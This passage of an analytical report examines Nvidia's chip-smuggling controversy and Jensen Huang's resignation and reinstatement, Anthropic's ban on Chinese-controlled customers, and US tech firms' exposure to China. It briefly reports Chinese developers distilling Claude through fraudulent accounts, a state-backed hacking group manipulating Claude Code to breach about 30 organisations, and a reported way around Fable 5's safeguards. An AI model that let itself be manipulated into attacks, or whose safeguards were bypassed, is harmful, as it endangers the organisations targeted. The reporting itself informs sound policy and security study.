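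Other methods give lower figures. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated from open sources that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts and company filings to trace at least $1 billion of chips that reached China in three months. Prosecutors' cases produce the smallest totals, because they include only shipments that the government thinks it can prove. A low estimate for 2024 and a high one for 2026 could both be right if smuggling grew quickly. But the estimates vary too widely to show whether China has obtained more Nvidia chips by smuggling than under licence.

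### Megaspeed

The most serious allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026), an unsigned article that compiles other outlets' reporting, says American authorities are criminally investigating whether the company smuggled chips to China. The Wall Street Journal saw records suggesting that Megaspeed arranged to send Chinese companies nearly $12 billion of top-end Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

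Spread evenly over 16 months, $12 billion is $9 billion a year, more than half of the China revenue that Nvidia reported for fiscal 2025. It is also $2.25 billion a quarter, more than double what the Financial Times traced for the whole market in one quarter of 2025. The newspaper may have found only part of the trade, or Megaspeed may have arranged shipments that never arrived.

Huang told the Senate that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. These denials are carefully limited to belief. Under the export rules, a company can have "knowledge" of a violation without believing one is happening, because the definition includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate disregard of warning signs. Huang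 mentioned only "recent media reports", but The New York Times had reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating Megaspeed, so it matters what Nvidia checked in the year between that report and his statement.

A supplier's incentive to check its customers depends on the penalty for an unlawful sale. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the sale's value. If a supplier keeps 70 cents of each dollar as profit, the expected fine, even at the maximum, exceeds the profit only when the chance of detection is above 35% (0.7 divided by 2). Criminal charges or a ban on exporting would lower that threshold, and a smaller fine would raise it. A supplier might therefore not want to investigate a large customer too closely, though the calculation does not suggest that Nvidia broke the law.

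Suppliers can also face penalties when a customer deceives them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million components that ended up with Huawei after a Chinese design firm ordered them as its own. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC faced a possible $1 billion penalty.

### Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed became a crisis for Nvidia because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a top Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. He had not publicly disclosed the relationship. Global Rift says American officials had reportedly concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. She has not commented publicly, and no published evidence settles the question. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information.

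| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 29 | The New York Times reports the relationship and the intelligence suspicions | Relationship later admitted; suspicions alleged |
| November 8 | Huang apologises to staff; the board opens an investigation | Admitted; documented |
| November 10 | The independent directors hire Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, to investigate | Documented |
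| November 12 | Huang resigns; finance chief Colette Kress becomes interim chief executive | Documented |
| November 17 | The board creates a security committee; its chair, Harvey Jones, says it does not intend to reinstate Huang | Documented |
| November 21–22 | Trump and Vice President JD Vance telephone Huang, directors and the board's lawyers | Reported by CBS News; Huang later confirmed some contacts |
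| November 23 | The board votes unanimously to reinstate Huang | Documented |

The board never fully explained the resignation. On November 8, Nvidia said the directors had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Four days later, it announced his departure without giving a reason. Between the two statements, the New York Times had reported that Huang had another relationship, with an executive who worked under him, allegedly in violation of company rules. The directors may therefore have acted because of his conduct as a manager rather than because of China.

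Nvidia explained his return more fully. It said the board was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead", and that "senior levels of the United States government" had helped persuade the board that he posed no security risk. The board was right to consult the government, because directors cannot investigate foreign spies themselves. But it reached its conclusion on security before its own inquiry had finished and before it had heard from the lawyers it had hired to examine the matter.

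The government was not a neutral adviser either. On November 20 Trump said he wanted Huang to apologise and go back, and afterwards he claimed to have "convinced" the board. At the Senate hearing, Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence. He also said that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The government was due a share of Nvidia's H200 revenue, and Global Rift reports that Trump's accounts have traded tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. It also cites an ABC News report that Trump was briefed on the relationship in autumn 2025, which Trump denies.

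Officials have since told Congress that they have no evidence that Beijing directed the relationship. That supports Huang, but only to a limited extent, because the officials may not have ruled out such direction, and Beijing could have taken advantage of a relationship it had not arranged. No published evidence shows that any information reached China through her. The public record contains no document comparable to Heinz Menking's report on American aircraft engines, which survives in company files.

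Investors wanted Huang himself back, and their pressure had little to do with Chinese sales. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) cites reports that the shares fell by 12% to 14% when trading opened on November 12, although they were down only about 4% by midday. They fell sharply again the following week. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they rose about 34% on November 23 and that the whole S&P 500 gained 5%. For a company worth $3 trillion, a 34% rise adds about $1 trillion, roughly 60 times Nvidia's China revenue in fiscal 2025. Few boards would keep an executive out over an unproven security concern when his return could add that much to the company's value.

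Nvidia kept the security committee after Huang returned. The committee has three members, must meet at least quarterly and will hire outside experts. Under Nvidia's original announcement, the national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, and on daily operations to the chief executive, who was then Kress and is now Huang. The company is also recruiting a chief compliance officer who will answer to a different board committee. These changes make it harder for one executive to suppress a warning, but they would not help if sales staff never passed the warning on. Nvidia has not promised to publish the committee's findings.

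### New limits on offshore data centres

Nvidia tightened its own rules shortly before the government did. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 7, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The requirement went further than the law at the time, but it came nine days after the New York Times report, when Nvidia had good reason to expect government action.

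The limit was also loose, because a provider could earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers. If revenue is proportional to the number of chips rented out, a company with 36,000 B200s could rent about 17,600 of them to Chinese companies and still comply.

The government's rule of November 19 sets an absolute limit. Exporters need a licence once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-controlled companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip,

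total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A B200 scores about 36,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the threshold.

Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies when the exporter knows how the buyer will use the chips, and also covers a later change of use. A data centre that already provides this much power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many customers headquartered in the United States. The government also made claims, which the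 law firm calls "contestable", about the legality of earlier offshore deployments. Some operators who thought they had found a lawful route may therefore have to defend what they did before November.

The Commerce Department announced the rule but apparently did not lead the work on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own rules. The wording suggests the White House no longer wanted to leave the matter to the department that had been licensing Nvidia's sales.

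Companies responded quickly to the rule. By November 25 Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report that Deutscher cites. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Owners also put thousands of high-end chips up for sale, apparently because they had intended them for data centres with Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues add that banks reportedly suspended loans for related projects. Nvidia had reduced its exposure slightly under public pressure, but it made the larger cut only when the law changed.

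### The December hearings

House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told its chairman, Tim Scott. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

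His admission was about what smugglers do and did not address what Nvidia knew. He maintained that the company had complied with the law, and pointed to Fleet Intelligence, new software meant to help detect smuggled chips. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. This is true when a server changes hands several times after Nvidia sells it, but it is a weaker defence when the buyer is a very large direct customer, because Nvidia could have compared that customer's purchases with its data centres and tenants.

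*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren saying that Huang had repeatedly lied to the public and investors, and "perhaps" to regulators, to justify selling chips to China. Her accusation goes much further than the evidence made public so far. Huang's change of position on smuggling shows that an earlier assurance was wrong, but to show that he lied, investigators would need evidence that he knew it was wrong when he gave it. The Securities and Exchange Commission has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

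Senators of both parties also wanted to know why officials had allowed the sales. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, and some members proposed summoning Nvidia's directors too. Scott told Nvidia to preserve all documents and messages related to the inquiry. Its files on Megaspeed should show which warnings its staff received and who approved the sales, much as Standard Oil's letters did for the senators who investigated synthetic rubber in 1942.

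## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its Claude models to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world, although those sales were legal. Nvidia, by contrast, mostly waited for the law to change. Anthropic's decision is the clearest case so far of a frontier AI company (one whose models are at or near the highest level of capability) giving up revenue to keep its technology from a rival state's firms. However, the amount was small, and Anthropic had commercial reasons as well as security ones.

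### The ownership rule

Anthropic already refused customers based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as RTÉ reported, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On September 4, Anthropic tried to close that route with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule bars any organisation whose owners control it from a country where Anthropic does not sell, including entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. The Decoder reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

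Anthropic argued that the Chinese state can legally compel Chinese-controlled companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to build products for the military. It also feared that they would copy Claude through distillation, or training one AI model on another's outputs. Finally, it gave the openly commercial reason that they could use Claude to compete with technology companies from the United States and its allies.

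Anthropic's ban was new in restricting customers by their ownership as well as their location. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated the change by calling it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, since both Anthropic and OpenAI already blocked users located there. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted by TRT World, more carefully called it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company.

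### An invented ownership chain

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a German software firm that wants to use Claude. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shenzhen company's share of the German firm's profits:

0.60 × 0.60 = 36%

By this method, the German firm passes the 50% test. But the Shenzhen company can outvote the Singapore company's other owners, and the Singapore company can outvote the German firm's other owners, so the Shenzhen company can decide what the German firm does. If Anthropic instead looks for a majority at each step, the German firm fails. The published rule does not specify a method, but its wording about control suggests the second. That method is also harder to evade, because under the first a parent could lower its apparent stake by adding another layer. Adding another 60%-owned company to this chain would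 lower the figure to 21.6%.

Other invented customers are harder to classify:

| Customer | More than 50% owned by a Chinese company? | Under Chinese control? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a French company | No | Unclear, because each owner can block the other |
| Firm 40% owned by a Chinese company that appoints most of the directors | No | Yes, but Anthropic would have to know about the appointment rights |
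| Firm whose registered owner in Singapore secretly holds the shares for a Chinese company | Yes, but not on paper | Yes, but Anthropic would have to discover the arrangement |
| Singapore firm owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there | No, because the owner is not a company | Unclear |

The US government's suspended affiliates rule would cover the joint venture if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List, because the rule applies to ownership of 50% or more. But legal pressure can also apply below 50%, so a Chinese parent with 45% of a company might be able to obtain its data as easily as one with 55%. The third customer hides its owner much as General Aniline did.

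### What the ban cost

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The following February, Amodei (2026) put the loss at "several hundred million dollars" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Neither said what period the figure covered or how it was calculated.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $5 billion in August 2025. By October 21 it was $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier, according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). If the ban cost $300 million a year, that was 6% of revenue at the August rate and a little over 4% at the October rate. Over those nine months, Anthropic added an average of about $670 million a month to its annualized revenue, enough to replace the loss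 in about two weeks.

A fixed estimate of the ban's cost probably understates later losses, because sales to Chinese-controlled companies would have grown as Anthropic grew. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If those customers would still have accounted for 4% of revenue, the ban cost Anthropic about $670 million in sales that quarter. But their share might well have fallen. Cook expected the ban's immediate effect to be modest because American AI companies already faced barriers in China and Chinese groups were choosing local models.

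The ban may also have led staff to leave Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who moved to Google DeepMind soon afterwards, wrote that he left in large part because he disagreed with Anthropic's statements about China.

### Distillation and other ways around the ban

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A developer can collect thousands of these explanations and train its own model to reproduce them. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

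Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run a similar campaign from April 22 to June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts the total at nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day.

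Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor of the accused. Fortune (2026) also questioned where illicit distillation ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic acknowledges that AI developers routinely distil their own models. It objects to fraudulent accounts and forbidden use, and its case is stronger on those points than on the technique itself. Anthropic is also an awkward accuser, since in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books.

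The ownership rule could do little to stop this. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba are all based in China, so Anthropic's older rule already excluded them. According to Anthropic, the developers it accused in February bought access from resellers, who spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

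Some Chinese companies used simpler methods. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) says that Ant, the financial group, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, while ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Others accessed Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. These methods reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law.

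Anthropic responded by looking for signs such as a computer set to a Chinese time zone. It also reportedly demanded identity documents from the holders of suspicious accounts (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*). These measures are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its fight against distillation, because any AI company would want to stop a competitor from copying its product, while blocking a ByteDance engineer who uses Claude to write ordinary code means losing a paying customer. But distillation and ordinary use are hard to separate, because the same resellers can provide access for both.

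### What the share prospectus discloses

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. A prospectus must warn investors about anything that could seriously damage the business, and a company that leaves something out risks a lawsuit. Lawyers therefore include many dangers that may never happen. Admissions about past events are more informative than these warnings.

According to the prospectus, which *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises, future American rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, and Beijing could restrict American models in return. Both would shrink Anthropic's market. But Anthropic already turns away Chinese-controlled companies, so an American law requiring this would cost it much less than it would cost competitors that still serve them.

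Anthropic repeats its finding that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after announcing the ownership rule, so the campaign cannot have prompted the rule.

The prospectus also covers distillation, which Anthropic says could let competitors offer similar products more cheaply and without its safeguards. The passage therefore covers both a commercial risk and a security risk. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says the threat to future profits would probably matter more to investors than Anthropic's strategic importance in the rivalry with China.

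According to Zhou's summary, Anthropic says that its measures for complying with export controls have not always worked, that it has voluntarily reported violations to the authorities, and that outsiders have got around its controls. Zhou does not describe the violations, so they could be anything from a clerical error to a serious lapse. The admissions are credible because a company selling shares has no reason to invent such failures.

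Zhou gives the same filing date, stock exchange and ticker symbol as the registration statement, but is less exact about the export restrictions of June 2026, calling them global. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad.

Even with the ban on Chinese customers, Anthropic is still exposed to China through its suppliers. According to the prospectus, a blockade of Taiwan or a war there could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years.

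### Why Anthropic imposed the ban

Critics have called Anthropic's policy positions self-interested. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would favour it. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that Amodei was using a later policy essay to tell investors that Anthropic's early compliance was an advantage. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that Anthropic wanted to "play it safe" before its share sale by telling the government that the company was on its side.

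Amodei answered the October criticism partly by pointing to the ban. He wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms and that it had given up "significant short-term revenue" to do so. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the company was maximising that year's sales. But Anthropic could still have had a longer-term commercial motive, since Amodei mentioned giving up only short-term revenue.

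The ban could benefit Anthropic commercially in two ways. It might slow Chinese competitors by denying them a tool for building their own products. It might also become law, in which case Anthropic's competitors would have to give up the same customers. These gains were uncertain, but the ban would immediately send business to competitors. Hughes (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that Anthropic expected to lose some customers to rivals. Chinese developers were also strong enough to gain from Anthropic's absence. By June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were all Chinese (Fortune, 2026).

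Fear of distillation is a better-supported motive, since Anthropic named distillation in the original announcement and has since spent money on countering it. But this fear explains only part of the rule, because the rule also covers overseas subsidiaries that only use Claude to answer customers' emails, and the developers that Anthropic later accused of distillation were already barred.

A wish to please the Trump administration is a much more plausible motive for the ban in the autumn of 2025 than afterwards. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* describes Amodei going out of his way that autumn to show that he agreed with the administration. But in January 2026 he called the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China a "major mistake", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and a month later he refused the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic was still tightening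 the ban in July, long after its relations with the administration had collapsed. It may have cared more about Congress, where senators of both parties wanted to restrict China's access to American technology.

Most of this conduct is consistent with conviction. Anthropic's leaders had long argued for keeping advanced AI from authoritarian governments, and they continued to do so when the president disagreed. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said AI companies had a responsibility to put national security first. He also said access to advanced chips was the most important factor that could let China catch up, so Anthropic did not regard its own ban as the main defence. Its support for chip controls could also be partly self-interested, because fewer sales to China could leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic.

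Anthropic could act on its convictions easily because little of its revenue was at stake. Nvidia earned 13% of its revenue from China in fiscal 2025, even after more than two years of export controls, and Anthropic probably gave up less than half that share of its own revenue. Anthropic's leaders most likely adopted the rule because they believed in it, expected it to give some protection from copying, and could afford it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if acting on the same principle cost a fifth of revenue.

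### Gulf investment

Two months earlier, Anthropic had made a decision that tested similar principles with much more money at stake. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Both countries are partners of the United States, not rivals. Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East, and Washington has approved large sales of AI chips to the Emirates. Taking their money is not equivalent to serving Chinese military suppliers. The comparison is still useful because Amodei's stated worries were about authoritarian governments in general, and both countries are monarchies that do not choose their leaders in competitive national elections.

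Amodei wrote that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. In 2024 Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds.

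He tried to limit the concession by seeking purely financial investment. He still opposed building very large data centres in the region, because a government could seize the chips or use them as leverage. The distinction is reasonable, since a shareholder without special rights cannot copy a model or switch it off. But he also saw that investors who might contribute to later rounds would have some "soft power" over the company, and he proposed to refuse if they asked for more.

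Anthropic announced on September 2, 2025, that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had joined a $13 billion investment round. It banned Chinese-controlled customers two days later. The two decisions are consistent, because the ban covers who may use Claude and not who may own part of Anthropic. But they suggest that the company acts on its worries about authoritarian states more strictly when doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars than when it might cost tens of billions. Another possible explanation is that Amodei considered China far more dangerous than the Gulf states.

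Foreign shareholders will have little formal power after the share sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, and a trust with no financial interest will generally choose most of the directors. Investors could still gain informal influence because Anthropic needs more capital. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand but has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Anthropic expects to pay for much of that from revenue, but if growth slows, it may have to return to the same investors.

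### Dependence on Washington

Giving up Chinese customers made Anthropic less vulnerable to the Chinese government but did not protect it from the US government, which penalised it twice in 2026 in disputes over matters other than sales to China.

The first began with a two-year, $200 million agreement that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Amodei refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and he cited the ban on Chinese-linked firms as proof of Anthropic's commitment to American security. President Trump nonetheless told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company then received a letter on March 4, 2026, designating it a supply-chain risk.

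The government had previously used this power against foreign companies such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) found no earlier case involving an American company. Amodei interpreted the designation as covering only the direct use of Claude within Pentagon contracts. Its indirect effects could be wider. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the case ends.

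Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that ruling remains in effect. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

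The second penalty came much faster. On June 12, two days after Anthropic wrote to the senators about Alibaba, the government ordered the company to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

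Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and find software flaws. It replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic in an open letter. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, but it also sells competing models, so even an American investor's interests can conflict with Anthropic's.

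The order also showed that the legal limits of export controls are unsettled, which makes it hard for companies to plan. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told Osmonbekov that export controls do not stop distillation because sending questions to a model over the internet does not count as exporting it. Yet the government had just used those controls to stop foreigners from sending questions to two models.

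The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The 18 days of restrictions may have cost Anthropic as much as its ban on Chinese-controlled customers costs in a year. Mowshowitz's figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, so losing 13% of revenue for 18 days would have cost about $300 million. The actual loss could have been much smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models.

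## Chinese revenue and operations at Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's companies

Anthropic could turn away Chinese-controlled customers without losing much because it had no other business in China to protect. Most of its American competitors are part of, or share an owner with, a larger company that sells advertising, software or cars to Chinese customers. Those sales are much larger than any AI revenue from China. The Chinese government could therefore respond to an AI decision it disliked by hurting those other businesses.

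### How much each company has at stake

American accounting rules require a separate revenue figure for a foreign country only when the amount is material, so companies don't publish enough for a full comparison. Tesla's figures are the clearest. Its *Form 10-K* (2025) shows $21.0 billion of revenue from China out of $94.8 billion in total, in a table reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting and Information about Geographic Areas* (2026).

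Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, about 11% of the $164.5 billion total revenue reported in Meta (2026). For 2025, the revenue note in edgar.tools' *Revenue* (2026) shows only a regional figure, $53.8 billion for Asia-Pacific. Microsoft's annual reports divide revenue between the United States and all other countries, but its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that China provided about 1.5% of revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports revenue by region. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public and files no annual report.

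| Company | Revenue from China | Share of total | Main source of that revenue | Staff, assets, suppliers and investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $3.7 billion in fiscal 2024 (calculated) | About 1.5% | Software and cloud services; AI sales not disclosed | Research laboratory and engineers; asset value not disclosed |
| Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Advertising by Chinese exporters; Gemini not offered in mainland China | Offices and some device suppliers; values not disclosed |
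| Meta | More than $18 billion in 2024 | 11% | Advertising to users outside China | Chinese advertising agencies; asset value not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No direct sales offered | Not disclosed |
| SpaceX, including xAI and X | China left out of its target market | No estimate | No AI sales planned | Some Chinese investors, according to court testimony |
| Tesla | $21.0 billion in 2025 | 22% | Cars and batteries | Shanghai factories, within a $4.6 billion asset category; Chinese battery suppliers |

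None of the large Chinese revenues comes from selling AI, and they give Beijing different degrees of leverage. Meta's Chinese customers pay to reach buyers abroad, so Beijing would hurt its own exporters if it stopped them. Tesla has a factory in Shanghai that it cannot move, as Ford and General Motors had in Germany. Tesla's Chinese revenue also understates its dependence on that factory, because it excludes the many cars the factory exports.

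The investor column is the least complete because Chinese funds can buy shares in listed companies on the open market, and American rules generally require shareholders to identify themselves only when they own more than 5% of a company.

### Beijing's levers

One way China can put pressure on a foreign company is to withhold approval of a merger between two foreign companies that both sell in China. In 2018 the American chip designer Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch company, after eight of the nine required regulators had approved it but China's had not. Qualcomm paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee. The United States and China were in a trade dispute at the time.

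Antitrust cases are easy to start and stop. China's market regulator announced an investigation of Google on February 4, 2025, within minutes of new American tariffs taking effect, and reportedly dropped it that September during trade talks. The timing suggests that China used the case mainly as leverage in trade negotiations.

Licensing rules and data laws affect AI more directly. A foreign cloud company needs a Chinese partner to operate its data centres in China, and a developer must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator. Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla take driving videos out of the country to train its software, and that the US government would not let Tesla train it in China. Tesla therefore had to work with less suitable data.

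Rare earths have been China's most powerful lever so far. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Musk said that the shortage was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot, and that Chinese officials wanted assurances that the magnets would not have military uses. China announced much broader controls in October. Under a truce the following month, it suspended those broader controls for a year, and the United States suspended the rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates. The truce also covered tariffs and farm goods, so rare earths may not have been the only reason for the American concession. The suspension of the American rule is still a strong example of Chinese economic pressure weakening a security rule, though the government made the concession and no company had to break a pledge.

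Two decrees issued in April 2026 gave China more ways to punish companies. Decree 834 lets officials punish foreign companies for harming Chinese supply chains, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to monitor China. Under Decree 835, a company could be penalized in China for complying with American sanctions. The decree can also apply to a parent company because of an affiliate's actions, even outside China.

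On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

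American companies that use Chinese models are exposed to China in a different way. DoorDash, for example, plans to run routine analysis on cheap Chinese models while keeping its most sensitive work with an American provider. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University warns in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) that such companies could one day stop receiving updates. The October draft would let them keep the models they have already downloaded, but it does not guarantee access to later ones.

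### Microsoft's engineers in China

Microsoft's most serious problem over China was that, for almost a decade, its engineers there helped maintain cloud systems it ran for the US Defense Department. Renee Dudley revealed this in July 2025 in ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*.

Pentagon rules kept foreigners from handling the sensitive data directly, so Microsoft used American "digital escorts" with security clearances. An engineer in China would work out a repair and send the commands to an escort, who entered them into the government's system. Some escorts earned as little as $18 an hour and knew far less about the software than the engineers they supervised, so they could not reliably tell a harmful command from a useful one. The data was unclassified but supported military operations.

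Microsoft replied that the arrangement followed government requirements and included other safeguards. Three days after the article appeared, the company stopped using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. The Pentagon tightened its rules for cloud contractors that September, and in December Congress added a ban to the annual defence law.

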